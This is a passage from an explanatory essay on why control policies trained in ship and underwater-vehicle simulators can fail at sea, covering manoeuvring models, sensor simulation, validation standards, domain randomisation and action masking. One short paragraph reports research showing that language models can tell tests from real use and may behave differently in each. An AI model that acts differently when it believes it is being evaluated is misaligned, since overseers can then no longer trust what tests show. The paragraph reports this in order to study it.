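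Most errors come from the right-hand sides, where each force depends on coefficients that differ from hull to hull. *Regularized Machine Learning for System Identification of Ship Free-Running Manoeuvres* (Suárez, Berndt and Abdel-Maksoud, 2026) lists four ways to obtain these coefficients: towing a scale model through a tank, using formulas and data from similar ships, computing the flow of water around the hull, or estimating them from recorded manoeuvres.

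Coefficients estimated from a recorded manoeuvre can fit the recording well and still be wrong. In a turn, a ship's sideways speed and yaw rate rise and fall together, so it is hard to tell from the recording which of them caused a given force. A fit can make one coefficient too large and another too small, and the two errors cancel in that manoeuvre but not in the next. Suárez and colleagues used the Abkowitz model, which writes the forces as long polynomials and has 65 coefficients in its full form, so errors can cancel in many ways. They reduced this cancellation by using fewer coefficients, more varied manoeuvres and fitting methods that penalise large values.

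An underwater vehicle also rises, rolls and pitches, so its model needs six equations. *Testing and Evaluation of Underwater Vehicle Using Hardware-In-The-Loop Simulation with HoloOcean* (Meyers and Mangelson, 2025) added such a model to HoloOcean, a simulator from Brigham Young University. The model computes the force of a fin as half the water density × speed² × fin area × lift coefficient × fin angle. At half the speed, the same fin angle gives a quarter of the force. The formula holds for small angles, but at large ones a real fin stalls, so the simulated vehicle turns better than the real one.

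### A wrong turning coefficient

For some purposes a single equation is enough. The Nomoto model, which Cui and colleagues' simulator offers as a cheaper option, describes only how a vessel's rate of turn responds to its rudder. In its simplest form it is

T × r′ + r = K × δ

where δ is the rudder angle. The turning coefficient K determines how fast the vessel finally turns at a given rudder angle, and T how long it takes to build up that rate. After T seconds it has reached about 63 percent of it.

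Suppose a vessel moving at 5 metres per second, about 10 knots, must shift 50 metres sideways to clear an obstacle dead ahead. It turns its rudder 30 degrees. In the simulator, K is 0.10 per second and T is 5 seconds, so the vessel settles into a turn of 3 degrees per second. Adding up its path in small steps shows that it needs about 107 metres of open water ahead. If the real vessel's K is 0.07, it settles into a turn of only 2.1 degrees per second and needs about 128 metres.

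A policy that has learned to start this turn 115 metres out would clear the obstacle every time in the simulator, but the real vessel would have moved only about 36 metres aside when it drew level with the obstacle. An error in the other direction would do little harm, since the vessel would clear the obstacle by more than it needed to. A policy that keeps tracking the obstacle can correct for some of the error, but not if the rudder is already at its limit.

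### Currents and waves

To include a current, the simulator computes the forces from the vessel's speed through the water, then adds the water's movement to the vessel's. In the example above, a current of half a metre per second toward the obstacle would reduce the 50 metres by about 12 during the 25-second turn.

*ASVSim (AirSim for Surface Vehicles)* (Lesy, Herremans and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulator for ports and inland waterways that assumes a nearly constant current. Cui and colleagues let the current's strength vary between 80 and 100 percent of a peak value and add a small random disturbance. In both formulas, the current is the same everywhere at any given moment. A real vessel leaving a harbour can have its bow in a crossing stream while its stern is still in slack water, and this difference in current turns the vessel off course.

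Waves are harder to simulate. According to *A Preview of HoloOcean 2.0* (Romrell, Austin and colleagues, 2025), most marine simulators treat the water's surface as a flat plane and add waves only as a visual effect. This matters little to an AUV 50 metres down, but waves can push around a vehicle near the surface and interrupt its communications.

### Sonar, radar and position broadcasts

A simulated sonar needs the vehicle's position and a three-dimensional map of its surroundings. One method is *ray casting*, in which the program draws lines outward from the sonar, finds the first surface each line meets, and returns the distance with some noise added. HoloOcean originally looked up the surfaces in a map prepared in advance. Romrell and colleagues point out that this sonar could not detect objects that a user's program added later. If a developer had used such a program to scatter new mines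 in every training episode, the vehicle's sonar would not have shown them.

In the sea, sound bends because its speed, roughly 1,500 metres per second, changes with temperature, salinity and depth. It also bounces off the surface and the seabed, so one object can return several echoes. The bending is usually small over a few hundred metres, but over kilometres it can hide an object completely. Romrell and colleagues mention temperature and salinity only as possible additions to HoloOcean.

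A simulator can also model sensor noise incorrectly. If it draws false mines afresh at every step, a policy can learn to wait for a second reading. That may not help in real water, where a rock that looks like a mine may look like one on every reading.

ASVSim imitates radar by turning each point hit by a simulated laser scanner into an ellipse, which widens with distance as a radar beam does. With a beam two degrees wide, a point a kilometre away becomes a smear about 35 metres across. This gets the geometry roughly right, including the blind areas behind buildings. But the simulated radar has no wave echoes or multiple reflections, and every surface reflects equally well, so a fibreglass dinghy shows up as clearly as a steel barge. Lesy and colleagues argue that wave echoes matter less on sheltered water. That is fair for a canal, but at sea those echoes can hide the dinghy. They have not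 yet compared the simulated images with real radar recordings.

Larger ships also broadcast their position, course and speed by radio through the Automatic Identification System (AIS). A simulator stores every ship's position, so it can easily supply a complete and current list of ships. Real AIS data has gaps because many small boats carry no transmitter, messages arrive seconds or minutes apart, and a crew can switch the system off. Cui and colleagues' simulator represents ships from AIS or radar as circles and coastlines as lines, and it adds small random errors to what the policy receives.

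### Delays and other traffic

A real vessel keeps moving while its computer processes a reading and its rudder swings over. At 5 metres per second, each second of delay leaves 5 metres less for the turn. A simulator can leave out the computing delay if it stops the clock while the policy computes. Lesy and colleagues tested a conventional route planner that steered through a simulated channel without a collision. It took a median of 1.3 seconds per decision, while autonomous vessels commonly decide once a second, and they judged it too slow for real-time use. Underwater communication adds further delay, because sound takes about two thirds of a second to travel a kilometre.

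The program also needs a starting position for every other ship and a rule for how it behaves. The moving ships in Cui and colleagues' training scenarios follow fixed loops at constant speed. Lesy and colleagues give each ship a random speed and heading. None of these ships gives way. A policy trained among them cannot learn what happens when both vessels try to avoid each other and turn the same way, or how to make its own intentions clear.

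Lesy and colleagues' simulator can also generate traffic that is unfairly hard to avoid. Their trained policy reached its goal in 57.2 percent of 250 episodes and collided in the rest, mainly with obstacles that the program had placed close to the vessel or directly in front of it. The vessel could only move forward and had a single steerable thruster at the stern, so it often had no room to escape. Real ships do not suddenly appear next to a vessel, so the 42.8 percent collision rate is a poor guide to how often this policy would collide in a port.

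### Fidelity against speed

The most detailed way to predict a ship's motion is to compute the flow of the water. Suárez and colleagues did this for a standard test hull on a computing cluster, with 400 time steps for every ship length travelled at the starting speed. They consider such computations too slow and computationally demanding for testing many conditions early in a ship's design. A learner needs thousands of episodes, so it needs a faster model. Using the MMG equations, Cui and colleagues put 65,536 simulated vessels through 50 commands each in 0.028 seconds on one data-centre graphics processor. That is more than a billion small motion steps per second, though the test covered only the vessels' motion.

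Simulated sensors and realistic scenery slow a simulator down. In Lesy and colleagues' training experiment, ASVSim ran in real time and took about 42 hours to complete 5,000 episodes. At that rate, the 200,000 missions that one SAMUEL run probably needed would take about 70 days.

More detail does not always improve the result, because each added effect needs measurements. Lesy and colleagues left out heave, roll and pitch partly because few of the necessary coefficients have been published for inland vessels. A six-equation model with guessed coefficients could easily predict worse than a three-equation model with measured ones. Realistic scenery does not help a policy whose only input is twelve numbers, as was the case for the minefield rules.

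A rough model can also be good enough if the policy keeps correcting its course. *Development of a Mathematical Model for Harbor-Maneuvers to Realize Modeling Automation* (2023) describes a model in which more than half the parameters were substitute values rather than measurements from the ship itself. The researchers still considered it accurate enough for practical use because they had used it to train an automatic berthing controller, which they demonstrated successfully. This is decent evidence that the model is useful for training berthing controllers, but weaker evidence that its predictions are accurate, since a controller that constantly corrects itself can compensate for a good deal of error.

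A more faithful simulation method is sometimes also faster. Romrell and colleagues compared HoloOcean's prepared map with direct ray casting on a simple single-beam sonar. Simulating 17 seconds took 28 seconds with the map and 6 seconds with ray casting, which also detected the newly added objects.

ASVSim and HoloOcean 2.0 (as its developers described it in late 2025) show how the intended use shapes what a simulator contains:

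| | ASVSim | HoloOcean 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Main use | Surface vessels in ports and inland waterways | Underwater vehicles |
| Motion | Surge, sway and yaw | Six directions of motion for torpedo-shaped vehicles; detailed models of other types in development |
| Current | Nearly constant | A separate setting for each vehicle; a current that varies by place in development |
| Waves | No wave forces | Flat surface; realistic waves in development |
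| Distance sensors | Laser scanner, imitation radar | Several types of sonar; laser scanner in final testing |
| Notable gaps | Wave echoes on radar, differences between reflecting materials | Effects of temperature and salinity |

HoloOcean would be the natural choice of the two for the minefield crossing. But it sets the current separately for each vehicle, so a user who wanted drifting mines would have to make sure that the same current acted on the mines and the vehicle.

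### Verification, validation and accreditation

The US Department of Defense separates three kinds of approval in *DoD Modeling and Simulation Verification, Validation, and Accreditation* (2024). *Verification* establishes that the program does what its developers specified. *Validation* establishes how accurately it represents the real world for a particular use. *Accreditation* is an official decision that the simulator is acceptable for that use.

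In the Nomoto example, verification should catch a programmer's confusion of degrees with radians. A program that solves the equation perfectly, but with K = 0.10 for a vessel whose K is 0.07, would pass verification and fail validation for avoiding obstacles. The same program might be accurate enough for estimating how long a straight passage takes, and an official could accredit it for that use alone.

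The American Bureau of Shipping, which sets technical standards for ships, gives a fuller example in its *Guidance Notes on Verification and Validation of Models, Simulations, and Digital Twins* (2024). The developers of a small underwater vehicle wanted to test its control software in a simulator before taking it to sea. They first checked each simulated part separately. They used automated tests to check the simple formulas for a sensor that measures speed and height above the seabed. The formulas for the fins are more complicated, so the developers also ran the simulated vehicle in a box or lawnmower pattern over flat sand and checked whether it dived, surfaced and turned on command.

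They then ran the vehicle's real control software in a simulated mission and compared the records with data from the sea. The errors in pitch, depth and angle of ascent had to stay below percentages taken from the vehicle's specifications. The guidance notes don't give values for these limits. The developers compared the tracks by eye. The team that built the simulator also did most of the checking, and the Bureau describes the check's independence as low.

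For military operational tests, the Department of Defense's *Modeling and Simulation Verification, Validation, and Accreditation for Operational Test and Evaluation* (2024) prohibits validating a simulator with the data used to build or fit it. A model with 65 adjustable coefficients can match the manoeuvres it was fitted to and still predict others incorrectly. Testers must also set the acceptance criteria at the beginning, so that nobody can choose a lenient limit after seeing the results.

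How thorough the checks should be depends on what could go wrong. In *Assurance of simulation models* (2021), the Norwegian classification society DNV recommends that developers first assess the application's risk and use it to decide how much confidence they need in the model. A later DNV presentation describes the danger as the model "fooling the user". In the American Bureau of Shipping's example, the highest level applies if the simulator's results feed into software that customers will receive without thorough tests on the vehicle. That level would surely also apply to a rule set used in a minefield straight after simulation.

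### Measuring agreement

Ship engineers use standard manoeuvres to compare a simulated vessel with a real one. In a *turning circle*, they hold the rudder over and measure the size of the circle. In a 10/10 *zigzag*, they put the rudder 10 degrees to one side until the heading has changed by 10 degrees, then put it 10 degrees to the other side. The *overshoot* is how much further the heading swings before it comes back.

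*Traceable Virtual Sea Trials in the Marine Robotics Unity Simulator* (2026) reports overshoots of 0.38 and 0.33 degrees in one such zigzag, well within the International Maritime Organization's limits of 10 and 25 degrees. These limits define acceptable handling for a ship, so meeting them does not show that the simulated vessel moves like the real one. Checking that requires running the same zigzag with the real vessel and comparing the results.

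Suárez and colleagues checked their detailed flow computation against measurements from benchmark tests of the same hull, including a 20/20 zigzag and a turning circle with the rudder at 35 degrees. The computation assumed calm, deep water, so the comparison does not cover waves or shallow channels. They then fitted simpler models to the computed manoeuvres. These models can contain errors from the flow computation as well as new ones from the fitting.

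Researchers often compare whole recordings using the *root mean squared error*. They square the difference between prediction and measurement at each moment, average the squares and take the square root. *A novel model-based parameters estimation combining local optimization and global optimization* (2023) applies it to 28 manoeuvres of a real ship. The error was larger in yaw than in the other two motions, and in turning circles the errors in sway and yaw grew with speed. These errors matter for collision avoidance, which relies on turning. An average can also hide a brief, large error as the vessel passes an obstacle. A model that predicts the next second well may still drift far off over a mission.

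Some checks compare one model with another. *Towards Real-World Validation of a Physics-Based Ship Motion Prediction Model* (2025) first compares a new model's tracks with those of an MMG model, which other researchers had checked against trials with a scale model. This connects the new model to a full-size ship only indirectly, and the errors of each comparison can add up. The paper therefore also compares the new model's predictions with recordings of real voyages.

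Cameras need a different measure. Lesy and colleagues took a program trained only on real photographs and had it mark the water in simulated images. They divided the area where its marking overlapped the correct one by the total area the two covered, and got 0.99 out of a possible 1. The images are thus realistic enough for that program on the one route they tested. They leave open whether a program trained on simulated images would work on a real river.

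### Real hardware, simulated water

Meyers and Mangelson ran hardware-in-the-loop tests with the CougUV, a low-cost torpedo-shaped AUV built in their laboratory. The vehicle stayed on land while HoloOcean computed its motion and sent simulated sensor readings to its onboard computer, which ran all the mission software except the programs that operate the real sensors. The computer's commands moved the real fins and also went back to HoloOcean, which used them to compute the next step of the simulation.

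Such a test can reveal a fin that turns the wrong way or an overloaded computer. On one mission run both ways, the average processor load was 26.5 percent in simulation and 27.4 percent in a reservoir. The load was slightly lower in simulation on all five missions compared, probably because the sensor programs were not running. A computer that reaches 98 percent in simulation would therefore probably be overloaded in the water.

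Meyers and Mangelson used more than 50 simulated runs to tune how strongly the vehicle reacts to errors in depth. They took the vehicle's properties from its 3D design, data sheets and approximate calculations. The tuned depth control worked well in the field. Heading control matched the simulation less well, especially at the surface, where small waves sometimes lifted the top fin partly out of the water. The HoloOcean simulator did not model this effect, and bench tests with real hardware would also have missed it because they still simulate the water.

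The evidence that the simulator reproduces the vehicle's motion is encouraging but limited. Meyers and Mangelson plot the simulated and real tracks but give no error figures. The simulation had no currents or waves, and the field tests had few disturbances. They also simulated a seabed with bumps more than four metres high, but the real seabed they report sloped gently. The field tests therefore support the simulator's predictions for a smooth bottom but did not check its predictions for a bumpy one.

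### Where the measurements stop

Every simulator has the same limit: a comparison shows agreement only under the measured conditions, and anything beyond them is extrapolation. *Reduced Order Model of a Generic Submarine for Maneuvering Near the Surface* (2022) describes a model built from data at 3, 6 and 10 knots and also tried at 15. Its developers could check the results at 15 knots only against a detailed flow computation. For a real vessel in a storm, there may be no trustworthy reference to check against.

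The Department of Defense's rules for operational tests allow some extrapolation. Testers may rely on physical law, compare the simulator with a more detailed one, or check it part by part in a laboratory, as long as they estimate the remaining uncertainty. This can work well when the physics stays the same. If an AUV's drag grows with the square of its speed at 3 and 4 knots, it will probably do so at 5. But a fin that leaves the water no longer follows the formula that applied when it was submerged, and measurements from calm water don't show this change. Under the same rules, a lack of real data for certain conditions may rule out accrediting the simulator for them.

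Data are most likely to be missing for dangerous conditions. Crews run turning circles and zigzags in calm, open water because waves and currents would distort the results and because they don't want to lose the vessel. Hardly anyone has recorded how a particular AUV behaves in breaking waves, with a damaged fin or beside an exploding mine. A developer could usefully check simulated sonar against dummy mines strung across a quiet bay. Checking the same simulator for a minefield in a storm would require sending vehicles into a storm and risking the loss of some.

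## Why learned rules can fail outside the simulator, and what training can do about it

An engineer who writes a steering rule by hand usually has a reason for it that also holds at sea. A learning algorithm keeps whatever raises its score, even though some of those gains may depend on features that exist only in the simulator. A simulator's errors therefore do more harm in training than in an ordinary forecast.

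### Regularities that exist only in the simulator

Grefenstette and colleagues illustrate the problem using the simulated plane that had to dodge a missile. One of the plane's six sensors was a clock that counted the time since the plane detected the missile. If every missile starts at the same speed, SAMUEL might reward a rule set that amounts to "Wait three steps and make a hard right turn". The turn would come at the right moment every time in the simulator, but it would fail against a missile that started faster or slower.

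A turn timed for the simplest version of the task could be badly mistimed in a more varied one. In the simplest version, every missile started at a range of 1,000 and a speed of 700. In the more varied version, the range was between 800 and 1,200 and the speed between 560 and 840. If the missile flew straight and the plane stayed put, the fastest missile starting at the closest range would arrive in two thirds of the usual time, and the slowest starting at the farthest range would take one and a half times as long. The turn would come too late for the fast missile and too early for the slow one.

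A rule based on the missile's range would work for every kind of start. But if training includes only one kind, a rule based on the clock can score just as well. It may even score better, because the clock is exact, while the range reading comes in steps of 100 units.

Shortcuts in the program can have the same effect. A simple simulator may check for collisions only at the end of each time step. A small vehicle that covers five metres per step could then pass through a buoy one metre wide, and a learner that found this route would receive the full reward. Cui and colleagues avoid missed collisions by checking the whole path that the vessel sweeps between steps.

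Even if a simulator's errors favour no particular behaviour, choosing the rule set with the best simulated score tends to overestimate how well it will do at sea. Suppose 1,000 rule sets would each succeed 80 percent of the time at sea, and the simulator's errors shift their simulated success rates at random, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The best of the 1,000 will typically score about 96 percent in the simulator, and the extra 16 points come entirely from the simulator's errors. Running more simulated episodes won't reveal this, because the same errors are present in every episode.

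### Training in one simulator and testing in another

To measure the effect of such differences, Grefenstette and colleagues used one version of their flight simulator for training and another as the target environment. In their first experiment, the versions differed in how the missile started:

- With fixed starts, every missile began at a range of 1,000 and a speed of 700 and pointed straight at the plane. Only the direction from which it came varied.
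- With variable starts, the range and speed could each differ from these values by up to 20 percent, and the missile could point up to 72 degrees to either side of the plane.

They trained and tested SAMUEL in all four combinations, for 200 generations each, and averaged the results over 20 runs. Every ten generations, they ran the top fifth of the population on 100 further training episodes and tested the best rule set on 100 episodes in the target environment.

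The second experiment used variable starts throughout and compared exact sensors with noisy ones. The noisy sensors added a normally distributed random error to the missile's range, bearing, heading and speed, with a standard deviation of 10 percent of each sensor's full range, or 36 degrees for the heading. For example, an error of 22 degrees would turn a true heading of 66 degrees into 88, which rounds to 90 at the nearest ten. Keeping the starts variable was sensible because, with fixed starts, noise in the range reading would have made the exact clock look even more useful.

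The results were lopsided:

| Training | Test | Success compared with a test under the training conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed starts | Variable starts | Much lower |
| Variable starts | Fixed starts | Lower early in training, no clear difference later |
| Exact sensors | Noisy sensors | Much lower |
| Noisy sensors | Exact sensors | No significant loss |

The researchers then took the best rule set from each run of the first experiment and tested it for 200 episodes in each of 21 target environments, which ranged in small steps from fixed to fully variable starts. Rule sets from fixed training got steadily worse as the starts became more varied, so even small differences apparently did harm. Rule sets from variable training did well throughout, though they did slightly worse on fixed starts than the rule sets trained on them.

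Grefenstette and colleagues concluded that the best training simulator matches the target. If a perfect match isn't possible, it is safer to train with too little regularity than with regularity the target lacks. Training with too little regularity slows learning and slightly reduces performance if the target turns out to be regular.

The experiments support this advice for the differences they tested, but in both, the harder version included the easier one. A missile at a range of 1,000 and a speed of 700 is one of the variable starts, and normally distributed noise often produces small sensor errors. Varied training therefore covered situations much like those in the easier test, and the experiments do not show that it helps in conditions outside the range of the training. The paper warns that there is no reason to expect SAMUEL to learn rules for situations it has not encountered, and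 that designers have to keep unintended regularities out of the simulator.

Schultz and Grefenstette's 1992 minefield simulator followed this advice only in part. It had noisy sonar and placed the mines and the goal at random, but the vehicle always started centred in front of the field. None of the altered test settings moved the starting point, so we don't know how much the rules depended on it. For example, if the field always had the same width, training could have produced rules that steered for the edge after a certain number of steps.

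### When cleaner training does better

More recently, Bono, Madan and colleagues (2024) found cases where it is better to train without the noise that the target contains. In *The Indoor-Training Effect*, they compare this to learning tennis strokes indoors, without wind, before playing outside. They built 60 variations of the video games PacMan, Pong and Breakout. To make a game noisy, they added small random numbers to the probabilities of what happens after each move. A move to the right might then occasionally lead to a position that the normal game does not allow.

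The researchers tested programs on the noisy game after training some on that same game and others on the clean version. Each result was an average over 500 separately trained programs, with 1,000 training episodes each. In many of the variations, the programs trained on the clean version scored higher, and the gap lasted until learning levelled off. The same happened with some changes more meaningful than noise, such as PacMan ghosts that moved normally in training but could teleport in the test.

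The effect did not appear everywhere. To find out why, Bono and colleagues counted the combinations of game position and move that only one of the two programs had tried during training. Clean training did as well or better when the programs had explored much the same combinations, while training on the noisy target tended to do better when their exploration differed a lot. The link is modest, with rank correlations of 0.43 for PacMan and 0.26 for Pong. By the paper's own definitions these figures should be negative, so Bono and colleagues presumably left out the minus signs by mistake.

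This fits the missile experiments quite well. With fixed starts, no missile began at a lower speed or pointed well to the side, so SAMUEL probably got little practice in many of the situations that variable starts lead to. The noise experiment also differs from the games, where the programs always received the true position on the board and the noise affected only what happened next. In the missile task the readings themselves were wrong, and when SAMUEL learned rules from exact readings, it never encountered such errors.

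Cleaner training is therefore worth trying when the clean simulator still covers the situations the vehicle will meet, and the noise mainly makes it harder to tell good moves from bad ones. An AUV entering a dock in slightly choppy water probably meets the same distances and angles as in calm water, so it could learn the approach in calm conditions. If a strong current can push it sideways past the dock, its training needs to include that. A developer can check this by recording which situations come up in noisy tests and counting how many never came up in training.

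The evidence comes from small games in which a program can list every position, and mostly from learning methods that keep a table of values. Bono and colleagues say it remains to be seen whether the effect holds in real environments and for neural networks. For a vessel, I would compare training without noise to training with it, and keep the noise in the final tests either way.

### Noise of the right kind

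Whether different sensors' errors are related matters as well as the amount of noise. Simulators commonly give each sensor its own independent random errors. Meeden checked this assumption in *Bridging the gap between robot simulations and reality* (1998) by placing two light sensors an inch apart and recording them for a minute. Their readings rose and fell together two feet from a 75-watt bulb, with a correlation of 85 percent, but the correlation was only 5 percent at one foot.

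Similar errors could matter a good deal for the minefield. Suppose each of two neighbouring sonar cells misses a mine 5 percent of the time. If the misses are independent, both cells miss it only once in 400 readings. If a cloud of bubbles blocks both cells at once, they could both miss it as often as once in 20. A policy that had learned to rely on the second cell to catch the first one's misses would then be unsafe.

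Meeden then tested whether more realistic noise improves the transfer to a real robot. The robot, a wheeled Khepera 55 millimetres across, had to keep turning toward a light while its heading was knocked off at every fifth step. One simulator gave the light sensors independent errors, and another gave them partly shared ones. In each of ten trials per simulator, a neural network learned the task in simulation, was tested on the robot, trained further on the robot, and was tested again.

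At a noise level of 5 percent, networks trained with shared errors and networks trained with independent errors did about equally well in simulation, and both scored much lower when they first ran on the robot. The drop was somewhat smaller for the networks trained with shared errors, but not significantly so. After further training on the robot, those networks scored 0.795 out of a possible 1, and the networks that had started with independent errors scored 0.763, a significant difference.

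Raising the noise to 10 percent gave lower final scores with both kinds of error, 0.770 and 0.757. This goes slightly against the advice to have too much noise rather than too little. The differences are small, though, and the robot had practised further before the final scores were taken, so they mainly measure how good a starting point each simulator provided. Unlike a small robot, an AUV in a minefield could not keep practising and would have to rely on what it learned in the simulator.

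### Systems that can recognise a test

SAMUEL's rules map twelve readings to a move, so they work the same way in a test and on a real mission. A more capable system may notice signs that it is being tested and change its behaviour in response. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues found that leading language models could tell records of tests from records of real use much better than chance. Hsu and Arnesen compared tests with real use and showed that behaviour can differ too. If a vessel used such a model to plan its missions, unnaturally tidy traffic or perfect position data could reveal that it was in a simulator. Making the simulator more realistic would remove some of these signs, but only records from real missions would show whether the model behaves the same way outside the simulator.

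### Fitting the simulator to the vehicle

The most direct way to narrow the sim-to-real gap is to measure the real vehicle and adjust the simulator until it moves in the same way. Engineers give the vessel a series of commands, record how it responds, and run the same commands in the simulator. They then choose the simulator's coefficients, written here as φ, to make the following sum as small as possible:

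Σ over t of ( x_real(t) − x_sim(t, φ) )²

Here x_real(t) is the measured motion at time t and x_sim(t, φ) is the simulated motion. After fitting the coefficients, the engineers retrain the policy in the corrected simulator.

The single-equation Nomoto model is a simple example. An engineer holds the rudder at 30 degrees and finds that the vessel settles into a turn of 2.1 degrees per second, so the turning coefficient K is 2.1 / 30 = 0.07. The same recording shows how quickly the turn builds up, which gives the other coefficient, T. A policy trained with a K of 0.10 might have learned to start its sidestep around an obstacle too late for the real vessel. In the corrected simulator, turning that late leads to collisions and lowers the payoff, so the learner should start turning earlier.

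Engineers can fit the simulator's sensors and delays in the same way. In 1993, Schultz and Grefenstette planned to steer their laboratory robots from a host computer by radio modem, with obstacle-avoidance rules making two to four decisions a second. At that rate, a half-second lag would mean that each command was based on readings one or two decisions old. An engineer could measure the time between a sensor reading and the resulting movement on a stationary robot, then add that delay to the simulator.

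Fitting can only adjust the coefficients that the equations contain. No value of K, for example, will reproduce the effect of a current that differs between bow and stern. Cargo, growth on the hull or a bent fin can also change how the vessel turns after the measurements are made, and a second vessel of the same design will differ slightly from the first.

A learned policy may also steer the vessel in ways that the recordings don't cover. Suppose the recordings include gentle turns at full speed and sharp turns at low speed, but no sharp turns at full speed. If the fitted simulator makes those turns look easier than they are, the policy may well learn to use them. The engineers would then have to record some of those turns, refit the simulator and retrain the policy, perhaps several times. This works for turns in open water but is much less attractive for manoeuvres that could sink the vessel.

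### Varying the simulator's settings

Domain randomisation accepts that some of the simulator's settings will be wrong. The program draws new values for them in every episode, so the learner cannot rely on any single one. If ξ stands for the settings of one episode, p for the distribution from which the program draws them, and J(π, ξ) for the average payoff of a policy π under those settings, training tries to find the policy with the highest value of

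E[ J(π, ξ) ], with ξ drawn from p

E means the average over all the settings that the program might draw. In practice, the program estimates it from a finite number N of episodes:

(1 / N) × ( J(π, ξ₁) + J(π, ξ₂) + … + J(π, ξ_N) )

where each J is simply the payoff of one episode.

Suppose a vessel's K is either 0.10 or 0.07, and the learner prefers the policy with the higher average score. Policy A starts its sidestep 115 metres from the obstacle. It succeeds and scores 1 if K is 0.10, but collides and scores 0 if K is 0.07. Policy B starts its sidestep at 135 metres and succeeds in both cases, but the longer detour reduces its score to 0.98. If the simulator always sets K to 0.10, the learner chooses policy A. If each value comes up half the time, policy A averages 0.5 and policy B still scores 0.98, so the learner chooses policy B.

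The result depends on how often the difficult setting occurs. If K is 0.07 in only one episode out of 100, policy A averages 0.99 and again has the highest average. Training that maximises average payoff will favour a policy that always ends in disaster in rare conditions if avoiding the disaster would slightly lower the payoff in all the others. Developers can make the rare conditions more common in training or raise the penalty for a collision. They can also train for the highest payoff under the worst settings in the range. That gives more protection, but one extreme setting can then make the vessel so cautious that it makes little progress.

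A policy with a memory can do better than a single compromise. After putting the rudder over, it can estimate from the vessel's rate of turn whether K is closer to 0.10 or 0.07, and adjust the rest of the manoeuvre. Cui and colleagues gave their policy a network that processes a series of recent observations so that it could adapt in this way. Their simulator randomly sets the current's main direction and peak strength at the start of each episode, and adds small random errors to the sensor readings and commands. The network can estimate the current's effect from the vessel's recent drift.

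Domain randomisation covers only what somebody has thought to vary, and only within the chosen range. For example, Cui and colleagues' policy never trains on a current that turns the hull, because their simulator doesn't vary the current from place to place. Drawing each setting separately can also miss combinations that are common at sea, where strong wind usually brings steep waves and poor radar returns. Widening all the ranges slows learning, and some of the extra situations may be impossible.

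A related method uses variation to keep controllers from relying on parts of the simulator that engineers don't trust. In Jakobi's approach, which Meeden describes, the simulator accurately reproduces only the features the robot needs for its task and makes everything else so unreliable that no successful controller could depend on it. For the missile task, this might mean starting the clock at a random value in each episode, which would make the timed turn useless. This can save a lot of work on the simulator. But the designer has to know beforehand which features matter, and the robot may never learn to use a helpful one that the designer left out.

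### Masking unsafe actions

Developers can also prevent some mistakes directly by having a separate program, called a mask, remove dangerous moves before the policy chooses one. Cui and colleagues' policy picks one of 18 headings spread around the full circle. For each heading, the mask computes how soon the vessel would hit another vessel or a round obstacle if both kept their course and speed, and blocks the heading if that time is shorter than a set limit, such as five control steps. It also projects the vessel's path over the same period and blocks the heading if the path crosses a coastline or breakwater or passes too close to one.

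The mask sets the probability of each blocked heading to zero and scales up the others so that they add up to 1. If the policy gives three headings probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the mask blocks the first, the other two get 0.6 and 0.4. If the mask blocks every heading, there is nothing left to scale, so the developer has to provide some other response, such as slowing down.

Masking roughly halved the training steps the policy needed, since the learner no longer had to discover every collision course by trying it. But the check assumes the vessel turns to its new heading instantly. At 10 knots, a vessel covers only about 26 metres in five one-second steps, while the sidestep in the earlier example needed 107 metres of open water. A heading can therefore pass the check when it is already too late for a heavy vessel to turn away. The mask also can't protect against an object the sensors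 have missed or a ship that suddenly changes course.

The mask doesn't enforce good seamanship either. The COLREGs, the international rules for preventing collisions at sea, determine which vessel has to give way and how. A turn that avoids the other ship but breaks these rules can still pass the mask and confuse that ship's crew.

A policy trained with a mask also gets little training in the situations the mask prevents. That is fine as long as the mask works equally well at sea. If a faulty radar leaves the mask without the data it needs, the policy has to handle close encounters that were rare in its training.

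### Transfers to laboratory robots and an ocean vehicle

The Navy researchers' plan to run simulator-trained rules on their Nomad 200 laboratory robots led to a published result in 1994. According to *Evolutionary Robotics* (Meyer, Husbands and Harvey, 2008), the robot had to get from a fixed starting point to a fixed goal within a set time, with the obstacles in new places in every trial. SAMUEL trained a population of 50 for 50 generations in simulation. The review reports a figure of 86 for the real robot, presumably the percentage of successful runs.

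This is respectable for a simulator that was known to handle delays and sensor errors badly. Moriarty and colleagues report a 93.5 percent success rate in simulation on a similar task, also after 50 generations. If this was the same experiment, the success rate was seven or eight percentage points lower on the real robot. The start and goal were fixed at the same positions in simulation and on the robot, so the trials did not test whether the rules relied on those positions.

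Meyer and colleagues list many other transfers, mostly to Khepera robots, for wall following, box pushing and a simple form of football. In one study, the box-pushing programs moved to the real robot with no loss of performance. In another, a Lego robot explored its area efficiently even though its real paths differed significantly from the simulated ones. A robot exploring an open area can tolerate such differences, but a vessel in a minefield may hit a mine if its path differs by a few metres.

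These examples show that rules from an imperfect simulator can work on real machines, but they are weaker evidence of how often they do, because a review usually contains more successes than abandoned attempts. Control errors also matter less on small wheeled robots, which stop almost as soon as their motors do. A vessel keeps moving after its motors stop, and water can push it between decisions.

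Ivan Masmitjà and colleagues tested a learned policy at sea in *Dynamic robotic tracking of underwater targets using reinforcement learning* (*Science Robotics*, 2023). A surface vehicle had to follow a moving underwater target using only measurements of the distance between them. A single distance places the target somewhere on a circle, so the vehicle has to keep moving and measure again from other positions. The policy chose these movements, and the sea experiments lasted more than 15 hours in total.

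The result is encouraging because real sound, waves and currents affected every measurement. The task is also well suited to transfer from the simulator, because a poor move makes the vehicle's estimate of the target's position worse only for a while, and the next measurements can correct it. A vehicle that makes a wrong turn in front of a mine has no chance to correct the mistake.

### A 17-ton vessel at sea

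*Sim2Sea*, by Cui and colleagues, comes closer to the dangers of collision avoidance. It combines domain randomisation, masking and a memory of recent observations. The researchers trained policies for two simulated areas, each two kilometres square. In one, the vessel had to pass a coastline and several fish farms, and in the other, enter a port through a gap in the breakwater. Each area had three fixed and three moving obstacles.

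They compared the full system with two other learned policies and a conventional method. Instead of the mask, the other learned policies used penalties and rewards based on either the COLREGs or velocity obstacles, a geometric collision check that the mask also uses. The conventional method followed that check without learning.

| Method | Success along the coast | Success entering the port |
|---|---|---|
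| Sim2Sea | 93% | 90% |
| Learning with COLREGs rewards | 83% | 77% |
| Learning with velocity-obstacle rewards | 77% | 47% |
| Velocity obstacles without learning | 70% | 67% |

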